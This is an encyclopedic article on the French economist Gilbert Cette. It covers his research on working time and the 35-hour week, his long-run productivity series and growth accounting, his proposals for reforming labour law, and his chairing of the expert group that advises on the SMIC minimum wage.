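# Gilbert Cette: career of a French economist and policy adviser

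## Training, INSEE and early work on working time

Gilbert Cette is a French economist who works on productivity, growth and the labour market. He has been a professor at NEOMA Business School since January 2022, and since October 2023 he has chaired the Conseil d'orientation des retraites (COR), the council that projects the finances of the French pension system. He worked for many years at the Banque de France and keeps a nominal affiliation there. His page on RePEc, an international index of economics papers, lists his affiliation as 99% NEOMA and 1% Banque de France. He has also chaired the expert group that reports each year on the SMIC, the French minimum wage.

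Much of his work measures productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or, in some sources, per worker. It can rise because people have more machines, so economists also calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured growth in capital and labour does not explain. If output grows by 3% in a year, and extra machines and hours account for two percentage points of that, TFP has grown by about 1%.

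Cette did most of this work inside or close to the French state. INSEE is the national statistics institute, and the Banque de France is the central bank. The Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE) is a council of economists that advises the prime minister.

### Studies and first posts

Cette earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Paris 1, according to his staff page at NEOMA Business School. Most other details of his early career come from a single profile at Speakers Academy, a speaker-booking agency. According to the profile, he also graduated from ENSAE, the French school of statistics and economics, and ran INSEE's division on growth and macroeconomic policies from 1992 to 1995. In 1996 he won an economist-of-the-year award, in a category for advice to public decision-makers on employment. From 1998 to 2000 he carried out a mission for the minister of employment and solidarity.

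Speakers Academy does not say who gave the award or what the mission involved. Agencies tend to write such profiles from the speaker's own CV, so the dates are probably right, but all four items remain unconfirmed. The agency also says he taught as an associate professor at Aix-Marseille II from 1995. He signed an article as an associate professor in 2000, which partly confirms this.

### From machine hours to working hours

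Cette's interest in working time grew out of his work on how firms use their equipment. His earliest article listed on RePEc, from 1981, deals with the efficiency of fixed capital in French industry between 1959 and 1979. Articles on shift work and the running time of machines followed through the 1980s. In the title of a 1986 publication, Cette, Brigitte Durand and Thaddée Tyl asked whether reorganising work was "une solution pour l'emploi" (a solution for jobs).

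The number of hours a machine runs each week equals the hours each employee works multiplied by the average number of crews that take turns on it. One crew working 39 hours runs a machine for 39 hours, and two crews working 35 hours each run it for 70. By adding crews, a firm can therefore shorten the working week and still run its equipment for longer. This spreads the cost of the equipment over more output and leaves money to pay for the shorter week.

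A four-day week is the bold version of this idea, since a plant can open for five or six days while each employee works four. Cette and Taddei (1994), *Temps de travail, modes d'emplois*, is a 249-page book on working time and job creation, subtitled "towards the four-day week?". Dominique Taddei, an economist, regularly wrote with Cette on machine time. Their later estimates with colleagues in other countries showed that savings on capital could matter a good deal to particular firms but were negligible for a whole economy, so shorter hours would need another source of money to create jobs on a national scale.

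### When shorter hours create jobs

In *Emploi, chômage et réduction du temps de travail* (2000), Cette set out how shorter working hours could create jobs. His central condition is that they leave unit cost, the cost to a firm of producing one unit of output, unchanged. The firm then stays as competitive as before and hires people to make up the missing hours. If unit cost rises, the gain in jobs shrinks and can turn into a loss.

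In this example, a firm with 100 employees cuts its working week by 10%, roughly the equivalent of going from 39 hours to 35. The figures below are rounded.

1. **Hourly productivity.** People who work shorter days tire less, and firms squeeze out slack time. Economists usually assume that the gain in output per hour equals between a quarter and a half of the cut, and most often a third. Output per hour then rises by 3.3%, each employee produces 6.7% less in a week, and the firm needs about seven more people to keep production where it was.
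2. **Wage compensation.** If the firm leaves weekly pay untouched, an hour of work costs 10% more and yields only 3.3% more. Labour cost per unit goes up by 6.7%, and the seven jobs are in danger.
3. **Public subsidy.** Seven people in work draw no unemployment benefit and pay taxes and contributions. The state can hand that money to the firm without worsening its own accounts. Cette put this at another third of the cut, or 3.3%, for at least five years.
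4. **Wage restraint.** Employees have to cover the last 3.3%, either through an immediate pay cut or, more often, through slower pay rises afterwards.

The subsidy cannot last, because employees gain bargaining power as unemployment falls. Wages then rise until unemployment returns to its equilibrium level, at which wage pressure and inflation are stable. At that point the state has no more savings to pass on, so the employees' share doubles to 6.7%. French pay per employee grew by about 1% a year between 1990 and 1998, so this share equals nearly seven years without a real rise. Cette considered the share both small and large. It is only a fraction of the cut, and firms can spread it over several years.

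An appendix to the article derives the same result from a model of wage bargaining. With machine hours unchanged, a cut in working time does not raise equilibrium unemployment as long as

η₁ ≥ η₂ + γ₁ + γ₂

Each term measures the response to a 1% cut in hours. On the left, η₁ is the gain in hourly productivity from reduced fatigue. On the right, η₂ is the productivity lost because each employee has fixed costs, γ₁ is the rise in the hourly wage that compensates employees for the shorter week, and γ₂ is the cost of shift bonuses. Weekly pay is unchanged if γ₁ is 1 and falls in proportion to hours if γ₁ is 0. If the net productivity gain, η₁ − η₂, is one third and there are no shift bonuses, γ₁ can be at most one third, so weekly pay falls by at least two thirds of 1%. The result depends on how wages are set. In the bargaining model, unemployment affects the level of wages. If it affects their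 growth rate instead, as in a Phillips curve, a single cut in hours leaves equilibrium unemployment unchanged.

Many economists thought the condition on unit cost unrealistic, mainly because every employee brings fixed costs. Cette replied that working hours in industrial countries had roughly halved since the middle of the nineteenth century, apparently without raising equilibrium unemployment. (In his introduction to the same journal issue, he recalled that Keynes in 1930 expected a 15-hour week within a century.) He also pointed to the Netherlands, where between 1983 and 1997 average annual hours per employee fell from 1,550 to 1,365, employment grew by 26% and the unemployment rate dropped from 9.7% to 5.2%. In France over the same years, hours barely changed, employment grew by 2.4% and unemployment rose from 8.1% to 12.3%.

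Cette's Dutch comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares one country with another and holds nothing else constant. In the same article he criticised Richard Layard, Stephen Nickell and Richard Jackman, whose 1991 book on unemployment used a chart of several countries to argue that shorter hours did not help. He showed that their pattern disappears over a longer period and recommended caution with such correlations, which should also apply to his own comparison. The studies he cited of particular cuts in hours were less encouraging. Jennifer Hunt found that large cost increases may have hurt employment in German metalworking after the 1984 agreement on a 35-hour week. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that protecting the pay of employees on the SMIC when France cut the week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982 may have cost unskilled workers jobs. Both findings fit Cette's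 model, since in each case lower wages or higher productivity offset too little of the cost.

Cette's own reasoning led to a harder objection, that cuts in hours are almost never reversed but reduce unemployment only temporarily. He thought the policy could be justified only if it brought forward a cut that collective bargaining would have produced anyway. Employees would then accept slower pay rises, because they would have chosen that trade sooner or later. If the policy went beyond what they wanted, they would refuse the slower pay rises, unit costs would rise, and equilibrium unemployment would end up higher than before.

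Cette tried to estimate how long France would have taken to reach a 35-hour week without state intervention. From the way employees had divided productivity gains between pay and free time since 1973, he calculated that a 10% cut in hours would have taken 15 to 35 years, depending on how fast productivity grew. He called the calculation too simple, but it suggested that employees would have to accept shorter hours long before they would have chosen them. He still thought the state had a reason to act, because the unemployed gain most from an early cut and take no part in the bargaining. Some of them also become unable to find any job after being out of work for long enough.

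### The 35-hour laws

By then France had put a version of this argument into law. Under the voluntary Robien law of 1996, firms that cut hours by 10% received aid if they also increased their workforce by 10%, according to evidence given to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, in 2014. These terms made no allowance for a gain in hourly productivity. Two laws named after the employment minister Martine Aubry, passed in 1998 and 2000, then lowered the legal week from 39 hours to 35. The first offered aid to firms that cut hours early and increased their workforce by 6%, which is close to the seven extra people in the example above.

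Cette published a short article on the Robien law in Futuribles, a French journal of long-range studies, in February 1997, and a longer one on the Aubry law in December 1998. In the second, *Les impacts de la réduction du temps de travail*, he and Gubian concluded that shorter working hours could create lasting jobs if they raised neither firms' unit costs nor the public deficit. They assigned about 40% of the financing to employees and warned that falling unemployment might set off wage demands and inflation. They thought much would depend on whether employers and unions could negotiate agreements that benefited every side.

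It is less clear whether he helped to prepare the laws. Speakers Academy dates his ministry mission to 1998–2000, which would have put him near Aubry while the second law was being prepared. The economists around Prime Minister Lionel Jospin also designed the first law on nearly the same split, with productivity covering a third of the cost, lower social contributions a little over a third and wage restraint a third. But several French economists were working with similar figures at the time, and Cette's signed articles analyse the policy without describing any part in writing it, so a role in the second law is plausible but unproven. He did advise the government on other subjects in those years. Cette, Debonneuil and colleagues (1998) wrote a report for the CAE on local service jobs, a subject he had taken up in Futuribles in 1993.

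Cette's early verdict on the 35-hour week was favourable, with conditions. He cited a ministry review of 15,000 agreements, covering 2.1 million employees, that firms had signed between June 1998 and September 1999. Many provided for wage restraint, mostly through slower rises later on, and he judged that the moves to 35 hours made by the end of 1999 had on the whole not raised unit costs. The firms in that sample had moved early, with aid on offer, so they probably found the change easiest. He gave no verdict in the article on firms that waited for the legal deadline.

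He continued to write about working time, and in 2003 Futuribles published another of his articles on the impact of reducing it. In 2004, according to RePEc, he, Nicolas Dromel and Dominique Méda published a study of what shaped employees' opinions of the cut, which is directly relevant to his condition that they should want it. In 2011 he examined the productivity assumption in a paper with Samuel Chang and Maty Konte on the diminishing returns to longer hours across countries.

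Later evaluations estimated that the two Aubry laws created or saved 350,000 jobs or more. *Grandeur de la controverse, misère du scientisme* (Eydoux, 2016) defended that figure, which rests on work by INSEE, the labour ministry and the research institute OFCE. Anne Eydoux wrote the paper for a campaigning group of economists, in a dispute with Pierre Cahuc and André Zylberberg, who deny that the shorter week created jobs and who had both written with Cette on the minimum wage. The estimate covers the laws as a package, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of shorter hours from that of lower social contributions, two measures that Cette's scheme combined.

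The real cut was also smaller than the official change from 39 to 35 hours. Many firms redefined working time to leave out breaks or travel, and a witness told the Assemblée nationale in 2014 that the real reduction was about 5%. In 2000, Cette had already assumed that hours would fall by only two thirds of the official cut, which shortened his estimate of the unaided wait to between 10 and 22 years. With a real cut of 5%, the firm of 100 employees would need three or four new people instead of seven.

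## Productivity research at the Banque de France and Aix-Marseille

### Posts in Paris and Aix-Marseille

Cette wrote his best-known papers while working at the Banque de France. He was contributing to the bank's Bulletin by 2003, according to his RePEc record, though it is unclear when he joined. By January 2012 he was director of microeconomic and structural studies, according to a Banque de France notice that let him sign documents for the department (*Délégation de signature*, 2012). A second notice from the bank gives him the same title that September. "Structural" economics deals with slow-moving features of an economy, such as technology, skills and regulation, rather than the business cycle.

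He later became one of two deputies to the director general for studies and international relations. The official register of the Banque de France (2017) gives him this title in September 2017 and mentions signing powers he had already delegated to staff, so he was probably promoted some time earlier. He still held the post in March 2018, when the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale questioned him on productivity, growth and jobs, according to the committee's minutes (2018). His main job at the bank probably ended when he moved to NEOMA Business School in January 2022. A later news report, Batinfo's *The economist Gilbert is appointed head of the pension guidance council*, still calls him a deputy there, most likely because it used an old biography.

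Throughout these years he also kept his teaching post at Aix-Marseille. An undated committee list from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), *Composition du Comité de pilotage*, shows him holding both posts at once and gives his university title as *professeur associé*. In France this is normally a part-time post for someone whose main job is outside the university, so the usual translation, "associate professor", can be misleading. In November 2022, after he had left, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics held a day of talks in his honor (*Tribute in honor of Gilbert Cette*, 2022). Philippe Aghion, Renaud Bourlès, Rémy Lecat, Jimmy Lopez and Jacques Mairesse, all co-authors on the papers below, were among the speakers.

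According to Speakers Academy, Cette became president of the Association française de science économique (AFSE) in July 2012. NEOMA Business School confirms the presidency but gives no dates. AFSE is a non-profit association founded in 1950 and open to economists from universities, government and companies. In his presidential lecture, Cette asked whether information and communication technology (ICT) was still a powerful engine of growth. Much of his research at the Banque de France deals with the same question over a longer period.

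### Growth accounting

Most of this research relies on growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. It splits growth in output per hour into two parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour

Here α is capital's share of income. If labour and capital each earn roughly what they add to output, α also measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. A share of one third means that 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%.

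Suppose output per hour rises by 1.5% in a year, capital per hour rises by 2%, and capital's share is one third. The extra capital accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth, and TFP for the remaining 0.8. With a share of 0.3, the value that Cette and his co-authors normally use, TFP growth is 0.9%.

Since TFP is what is left over, any mistake in the other figures ends up in it. If capital per hour in the example had really grown by 3%, TFP growth would be only 0.5%.

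Capital is the hardest part to measure because nobody counts every machine and building in a country. Economists estimate it by adding up past investment and subtracting wear. Cette and his colleagues assume that equipment loses 10% of its remaining value each year and buildings 2.5%. A machine bought for €100 therefore counts as €90 after one year and €81 after two.

### Productivity since 1890

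Cette's largest project was to build productivity series that go back to 1890. He began with Yusuf Kocoglu and Jacques Mairesse, covering France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (2014), which he wrote with Antonin Bergeaud and Rémy Lecat, who both worked at the Banque de France, extended the work to 13 countries. The three later added four countries and put the data online. They also wrote a book on growth for general readers, which the publisher Odile Jacob lists as *The True Impacts of Growth*.

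The authors needed data on GDP, employment, average working hours and investment for each country. They used national accounts for recent decades and estimates by economic historians, above all Angus Maddison, for earlier ones. They converted monetary values into dollars at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels. They also reduced the capital stock to allow for damage in the two world wars, the Spanish civil war and Japanese earthquakes.

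Cette and his co-authors found two waves of productivity growth. The first followed the spread of electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry. Before the First World War, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States and the countries that now form the euro area. Growth in the United States reached around 5% a year after 1933, while Europe and Japan saw a similar surge only after 1945. The second wave came from information and communication technology. It was shorter and much smaller, and it was clearest in the United States.

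Bergeaud and colleagues use Paul David's history of the dynamo to explain the long delay between an invention and its effect on productivity. Engineers had a practical dynamo design in 1867, but American industry only converted to electricity on a large scale after 1914. Factories still had working steam and water equipment, and adding electric motors to an old layout raised productivity only a little. The large gains came once firms redesigned the whole building, which required architects and engineers with experience that took years to build up.

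The series also show that poorer countries do not automatically catch up with richer ones. Europe closed most of its gap with the United States between 1945 and the 1990s, but then the gap began to widen again. For some years near the end of the century, France, Norway and the Netherlands had higher productivity than the United States. The authors attribute this to "very particular reasons". Norway had oil, and all three countries combined short working hours with low employment rates. The last hours of a long week usually add less than the first, and people with low productivity are the most likely to be out of work. A country where fewer people work fewer hours can therefore have high output per hour without being more advanced. Cette had encountered the effect of working hours in his research on the 35-hour week, where it helped to offset the cost of shorter hours.

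The authors used a statistical test to find dates when the trend in productivity changed. These dates coincided with wars, oil shocks and financial crises, and with large economic reforms in Canada and Sweden in the 1990s. The test cannot show what caused a change, so the link to the reforms rests on timing alone. It also confirmed that American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Because the slowdown began before the financial crisis, the authors doubted that ICT would contribute much more. Their view was close to that of Robert Gordon, the American economist who named the "one big wave" and expected slow growth to last.

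The authors acknowledge that the data are weak. They use today's borders throughout, a strong assumption for Germany, and they trust orders of magnitude more than exact figures. The wars also cut the series into short pieces, on which the test works badly. For Canada and the United States, the test placed a break in 1926 or 1927, and the authors moved it to 1928 by hand, which improved the fit.

The dates of the big American wave are uncertain, though its existence is much better established. The summary of the 2014 paper puts the acceleration in the 1920s and 1930s, while the main text puts it in the 1930s and 1940s. An article by the same three authors, published by the Banque de France (2017), puts the wave between the 1940s and the 1960s. They had smoothed the data to bring out cycles of about 30 years, so turning points cannot be dated precisely.

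The journal version of this work, *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012* (2016), has 110 citations on the EconPapers index.

### What schooling and newer equipment explain

In *The role of production factor quality and technology diffusion in 20th century productivity growth*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2016) tried to explain more of the waves of TFP growth. An hour of work by someone with 12 years of schooling should produce more than an hour by someone with six, and a new machine should produce more than an old one. Ordinary growth accounting ignores both differences, so it counts their effects as TFP.

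The authors estimated these effects for 17 countries from 1890, then settled on round values. Workers become 7% more effective with each extra year of average schooling, and equipment becomes 10% less effective with each extra year of average age. Labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, so an extra year of schooling raises output per hour by about 4.9%, and an extra year of equipment age lowers it by about 3%.

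These values can be used to check the result for the United States. Average schooling there rose by more than two years between 1935 and 1955, as secondary education spread. At 4.9% per year of schooling, two extra years add roughly 10% to output per hour over two decades, or half a percentage point a year. The authors estimate 0.42 points a year for 1913 to 1950.

| | Share of TFP growth explained by schooling and age of equipment, 1890–2010 |
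|---|---|
| Japan | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 25% |
| United States | 21% |
| Euro area | 17% |

Schooling accounts for most of the explained part. The age of equipment mattered mainly during reconstruction after 1945, when Europe and Japan replaced so much of their equipment. Accounting for both factors lowers the peak of the big American wave by a quarter, but they explain very little of the ICT wave because American schooling had almost stopped rising by then.

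The authors then added the spread of electricity and ICT. A country's technology and its productivity can each drive the other, so they predicted each country's use of a technology from its trading partners' earlier use, giving more weight to nearby countries. By their estimates, 1% more electricity per person raises productivity by almost 0.1%. Adding electricity and ICT reduces the part of the big American wave that was still unexplained by nearly 40%. Schooling, the age of equipment and the spread of ICT together explain about 35% of the ICT wave. Between 0.6 and 1 percentage point of growth a year remains unexplained. The authors suggest better management, new ways of financing firms and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms as possible explanations, but they did not measure any of these.

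The exact shares are uncertain. The authors count years of schooling but do not measure its quality, which differs between countries and has changed a great deal since 1890. They first estimated the effect of ageing equipment over the whole period at about 3% a year, well below the 10% they used. They got closer to 10% when they measured productivity per worker, and they chose that figure partly because other studies supported it. A lower value would reduce the share attributed to equipment.

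The results were also unstable after 1950. When the authors let the data determine the weight of capital for 1950 to 2010, they got 0.64, more than twice the usual value, and the effect of schooling was no longer statistically significant. They think this happened because schooling and capital grew together in those years, which makes their effects hard to separate. The longer series helps with this problem, which is a good reason to prefer their estimates for the full period.

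Economists also disagree on a more basic point, how to split growth between capital and TFP. Firms often buy machines because a new technology has made them worth buying. Ordinary growth accounting credits the resulting growth to capital, but Jakob Madsen credited it to TFP. Bergeaud and colleagues report that he found TFP accounted for 1.81 percentage points of the 1.87% annual growth in GDP per person in rich countries since 1870. With his method, even more of the two waves remains unexplained. Neither method is wrong. Growth accounting measures how much of the growth came with extra capital, while Madsen's approach is closer to estimating what would have happened without new technology.

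### Regulation in supplier industries

Cette also examined government policy as a possible cause of slow productivity growth. Every industry buys electricity, transport, telecoms and professional services, and in many countries regulation shields the sellers from competition. In an article in the Review of Economics and Statistics, Cette, Renaud Bourlès, Jimmy Lopez, Jacques Mairesse and the OECD economist Giuseppe Nicoletti studied whether this protection also slows productivity growth in the industries that buy these services.

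Protected suppliers charge more, but the research focused on how they weaken their customers' incentive to improve. A manufacturer that becomes more efficient has to share the gain with any supplier strong enough to raise its prices. In the model, this matters most for industries that are already close to the world's best, which can only grow by innovating.

They tested the idea on 20 industries in 15 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007. The OECD scores how far regulation restricts competition in each supplier industry, and the authors weighted these scores by how much each industry buys from those suppliers. If one industry spends 20% of the value of its output on regulated services and another spends 5%, the same rules count four times as much for the first. They found that anti-competitive regulation in supplier industries had slowed TFP growth, and more so in industries close to the productivity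 frontier.

In a follow-up on 13 industries, Cette, Lopez and Mairesse estimated how the effect works. A good part of it, though less than half, came from lower investment in ICT and R&D, with R&D mattering more. This fits an earlier finding by Cette and Lopez that, in 11 OECD countries between 1981 and 2005, ICT spread further where people had more education and less where markets were rigid. They also found that both links grew stronger over time.

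The weighting is the best feature of this research because it lets the authors compare industries that are subject to the same national rules but exposed to them to different degrees. But governments often loosen regulation alongside other reforms, some of which may also help the industries that buy most from regulated suppliers. The scores also measure the rules as written, which can differ from how officials apply them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is plausible and supported by several of the group's papers, though these share much of the same data.

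### Robots, credit and the labour share

In 2021 Cette, Aurélien Devillard and Vincenzo Spiezia estimated how much industrial robots had contributed to productivity in 30 OECD countries between 1975 and 2019. They again used growth accounting, with robots as a separate type of capital. They counted both the increase in output per hour from giving each worker more equipment and any increase in TFP from robots improving the way a factory works.

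The contribution was significant only in certain places and periods: Germany and Japan from 1975 to 1995, France and Italy from 1995 to 2005, and several countries in eastern Europe after 2005. The authors concluded that robots had not brought about a general revival in productivity. The first effect could hardly have been large, since robots make up a tiny part of any country's capital. The second is harder to estimate, because the effect of robots on TFP has to be separated from many others. The conclusion applies to industrial robots up to 2019 and does not cover later kinds of automation.

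In a 2019 paper, Cette, Philippe Aghion, Bergeaud, Lecat and Hélène Maghin used the Banque de France's ratings of French manufacturing firms to study how credit affects productivity. They found that easier credit helps firms invest but also keeps weak firms in business, so productivity grows fastest when credit is neither very tight nor very easy. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics summary reports only "some evidence" for this pattern across sectors. The evidence on individual firms is stronger because a 2012 change in central bank lending rules eased credit for some of them but not others.

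Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon studied the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Contrary to what many economists had reported, they found no general decline across rich countries after correcting for the choice of starting year, self-employment income and housing income, although the share had fallen in the United States since about 2000.

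## Advice on labour law and the minimum wage

Alongside his research, Cette advised the government, often through the CAE. NEOMA Business School describes him as a former member of the council. In 2004 he and the economist Patrick Artus wrote a CAE report on productivity and growth. In *Les leviers de la croissance française* (2007), Aghion, Cette, Élie Cohen and Jean Pisani-Ferry examined how France could gain an extra percentage point of growth.

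According to the CAE's Spanish summary, *Las palancas del crecimiento francés* (2007), French employees produced a lot per hour, but the country used too little of its available labour, invested too little and had rigid markets for labour, goods and services. The authors wanted reforms to raise potential growth, the rate an economy can keep up without running short of workers or equipment. Cette returned to the subject after the financial crisis in *Crise et croissance* (2011), written with Aghion, Cohen and Mathilde Lemoine.

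### Collective agreements in place of the labour code

In the CAE report *Refondation du droit social*, Barthélémy and Cette (2010) proposed replacing much of the labour code with collective agreements between employers and unions. Jacques Barthélémy is a lawyer who founded a firm specialising in employment law.

French employees are covered by the labour code, industry agreements, company agreements and their own contracts. When two of these conflict, the rule more favourable to the employee traditionally applies. In October 2010 Cette and his co-author presented their argument in slides titled *Relativiser l'autonomie du contrat de travail à l'égard du tissu conventionnel*. They thought the code left little room for negotiation, despite some loosening. They also cited research suggesting that strict protection of existing jobs discourages hiring and prolongs unemployment, and that the law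 should protect people more and particular jobs less.

Under their scheme, an agreement could depart from most of the labour code if unions representing a majority of employees signed it. It could not override fundamental rights or international law, and the code would still apply wherever the two sides had not agreed. A firm with seasonal orders could, for example, offer job guarantees in return for longer working weeks in the autumn. Lawmakers cannot write that exchange into a uniform code, because they do not know what each side values. Cette had relied on the same kind of bargain in his work on the 35-hour week.

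The proposal also affected individual contracts. Under the favourability rule, employees can keep any contract term that is better than a new agreement. In an article in the Revue française d'économie, Barthélémy and Cette argued against keeping this rule because a few refusals can undo the agreement. The 2010 report contained a more limited suggestion, that a national agreement list the contract terms a company agreement could change temporarily. In a reply to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale, the labour minister linked this idea to "flexicurity", which combines easier hiring and dismissal with better guarantees for people between jobs.

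The main objection is that employees may have too little bargaining power. Only about one French employee in ten belongs to a union, and many small firms have no union representative. Staff who fear for their jobs may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Firms in the same industry may also undercut one another if each can negotiate its own rules. The majority requirement and the fallback to the labour code partly address this objection, since unions can refuse to sign and keep the existing rules. These safeguards offer less protection when an employer can credibly threaten to close a site.

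Parliament and successive governments adopted parts of this approach in stages. In *Refonder le droit social par la négociation collective* (2013), Barthélémy and Cette welcomed the national agreement of 11 January 2013 between employers and unions as a first step. Their 2015 book, *Reconstructing Social Law to Reform How the Labour Market Functions*, written for the progressive think tank Terra Nova, restated the full proposal.

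The labour law of August 2016, named after the minister Myriam El Khomri, came close to their design on working time and paid leave. It separated mandatory rules from those that agreements can set, and added default rules for firms without an agreement. For instance, the default overtime premium is 25% for the first eight extra hours a week, but a company agreement can reduce it to 10%, even if the industry agreement sets a higher rate. The law also moved towards requiring majority support for company agreements.

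President Emmanuel Macron's ordinances of September 2017 extended the priority of company agreements over industry agreements to most subjects, though industries kept control of minimum pay scales and job classifications. They also let a company agreement override individual contracts on pay, hours and place of work, and let the employer dismiss an employee who refuses the change. This goes beyond the temporary changes suggested in 2010. But much of the code, including most of the law on dismissal, still binds employers whatever they agree with unions. In very small firms without a union representative, the employer can propose an agreement directly to the staff, which weakens the union safeguard in the original proposal.

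It is hard to say how much Barthélémy and Cette influenced these reforms. Jean-Denis Combrexelle, a former head of the labour ministry's industrial relations department, gave the government a report with similar recommendations in September 2015, the month their book came out. Barthélémy and Cette (2019) called for further reform in a note for Terra Nova, proposing a single body of law for all workers, including the self-employed, with protection that varies with a person's autonomy and responsibility.

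### How the SMIC rises

Cette's advice on the minimum wage also favoured negotiation over automatic rules. The SMIC dates from a law of January 1970. It replaced an earlier minimum wage that followed prices alone, and parliament wanted low-paid employees to share in economic growth as well. The formula for the annual increase is now:

SMIC rise = inflation + ½ × (wage growth − inflation) + any discretionary increase

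Inflation here means the rise in consumer prices, excluding tobacco, for the poorest fifth of households. Wage growth means the rise in the basic hourly wage of manual and clerical workers, excluding bonuses and overtime. If prices rise by 2% and this wage by 3%, the real wage rises by 1%. The SMIC then rises by inflation plus half of that real gain, or 2.5%. The government can also add a discretionary increase.

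If wages rise more slowly than prices, the wage part is zero and the SMIC follows inflation. This first happened in 2008. The SMIC also rises before January once prices have gone up by at least 2% since the last increase.

The present indices date from a decree of February 2013. According to the Ministère du Travail (2013), the decree introduced the new measure of inflation. It also added clerical workers to the wage index, which had covered only manual workers.

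The formula is less clear when prices fall. In *La revalorisation automatique du SMIC*, Cette and Wasmer found three readings that fit the legal texts and recommended the most robust. If prices fall by 1% and wages do not move, the real wage rises by 1%, and half of that gain is 0.5%. Adding the price change of −1% to this gives a cut of 0.5% in the SMIC, while leaving it out gives a rise of 0.5%.

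Discretionary increases accounted for 60% of the SMIC's gain in purchasing power between 1970 and 2002, according to the first report of the SMIC expert group, *Salaire minimum interprofessionnel de croissance* (2009). The move to the 35-hour week then left France with several guaranteed monthly minimums, depending on when a firm had cut its hours. Parliament aligned them with the highest, which raised the purchasing power of the hourly SMIC by 11.4% between 2003 and 2006.

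### Member and chair of the expert group

Parliament created the group by law in December 2008, under President Nicolas Sarkozy. It advises the government and the national collective bargaining commission, but the government decides. The same law moved the annual minimum wage increase from July to January, so that industries could take it into account in their pay talks.

On 23 May 2009, the prime minister appointed the group's first members, with Paul Champsaur as chair and Cette, Martine Durand, Francis Kramarz and Étienne Wasmer as the other members. They had just over two weeks to write their first report. Later that year, the group agreed unanimously on its advice about the January 2010 increase, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

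A later report by the same group, probably from 2012, still lists Cette as a member. In May 2013 the government appointed a new group under François Bourguignon that did not include Cette. The group's 2014 report lists Pierre Cahuc as a member.

Cette returned as chair in August 2017, under an official order of 23 August cited in the group's 2017 and 2020 reports. NEOMA's staff profile gives 23 August 2021 as the date he became chair, but the school's own press release of July 2021 already describes him as president of the group. His second term began under a new order by the prime minister, dated 18 August 2021 and cited in the group's 2021 report. The profile may have combined the day of the 2017 order with the year of the 2021 one.

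He was still chair in the 2022 report and when the group visited the German minimum wage commission in Berlin, most likely in 2023. By November 2024 Stéphane Carcillo, an economist at the OECD, had replaced him.

### What the group recommended under Cette

In 2017 the group advised the government against a discretionary increase in the minimum wage in January 2018. It repeated this advice in later years, including 2019 and 2021. Its reasons concerned jobs, public money and poverty.

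A higher SMIC makes it more expensive to hire people with few qualifications. Since the early 1990s, French governments have offset this cost by reducing employers' social contributions on low wages. The group thought that this relief saved jobs but was expensive. By 2021 it had reached its limit, because employers paid only the contribution for workplace accidents and occupational diseases on a wage at the SMIC. Employers would therefore bear the full cost of any further increase in the SMIC unless the state found another way to help them. A study that the group commissioned and published in 2022 found that raising the SMIC reduced employment in France.

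The group argued that raising the SMIC is a poorly targeted way to reduce poverty, because only 23% of the people who gain directly from an increase live in households below the poverty line. Most poor workers are poor because they work too few hours or have a large family to support, and a higher hourly wage does little for someone with few hours. The group preferred the *prime d'activité*, a state benefit for people with low earnings that is adjusted to household income. In 2019 it reported simulations in which that year's increase in the benefit reduced poverty more than either a SMIC rise of the same €100 a month or one with the same net cost to public finances.

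This is the group's strongest argument, but people lose part of the benefit when their pay goes up. The group acknowledged in 2021 that training and promotion brought low-paid employees less extra income than before. Under Carcillo, the group gave the example in its 2024 report of a couple with one earner on the SMIC. If that person's gross pay rises by 10%, only a quarter of the increase reaches the couple's net income.

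Cette's group also wanted to change the formula itself, and in 2017 it put forward two options:

- **End the link to wages.** The SMIC would still follow prices, so its purchasing power would be safe, but any real increase would be up to the government.
- **End all automatic increases.** The government would set the SMIC each year, perhaps with a commitment to maintain its purchasing power over three or five years.

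Of the 35 OECD countries at the time, 27 had a national minimum wage, and 23 of those had no automatic increases. Belgium, Luxembourg and Slovenia linked theirs to inflation, and only France linked its minimum wage, the SMIC, to both prices and wages. The group expected either option to leave more room for collective bargaining, since automatic SMIC increases largely determined the minimum pay scales in each industry.

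It also worried about a loop in which the SMIC pushes up other wages, which then push up the SMIC. There is little evidence that such a loop is strong. In an annex to the 2017 report, Erwan Gautier of the Banque de France estimated that a 1% real increase in the SMIC raises industry minimums near the SMIC by about 0.5%, and those at twice the SMIC by 0.15%. Even if the reference wage rose by the full 0.5%, the formula would raise the SMIC by only half of that, or 0.25%. Gautier also found that the SMIC's direct effect on actual basic wages was fairly small in the short run.

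The choice between the two options would have mattered a great deal during the inflation that began in 2021. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, the SMIC rose by 17% and prices by about 15%. Most of this increase came from the link to prices, which the first option would have kept. Under the second, low-paid employees would have depended on the government to act quickly. The link also had a side effect that the group disliked. Because higher wages rose more slowly than the SMIC, the share of employees directly affected by its January increase reached a record 17.3% in 2023.

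In 2017 the group rejected two ideas that were more radical. It saw no case for a regional SMIC, because living costs can differ as much within a region as between regions. It also advised against a lower rate for young people and preferred to reform apprenticeships, partly because earlier plans for special youth contracts had provoked fierce protests. In 2021 it supported a minimum income, set through collective bargaining, for some self-employed people who depend on one platform, such as drivers and couriers. Cette and Barthélémy had proposed something similar in 2019.

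### The unions' criticism

Unions objected above all that the group never supports a discretionary increase. The CGT (2021), one of the largest French union confederations, called this an ideological position and noted that every report since 2009 had recommended only the legally required increase. Yves Veyrier, the head of another confederation, Force Ouvrière, complained in *SMIC : pour un vrai coup de pouce !* (2021) that governments use the reports to justify doing no more than the law requires.

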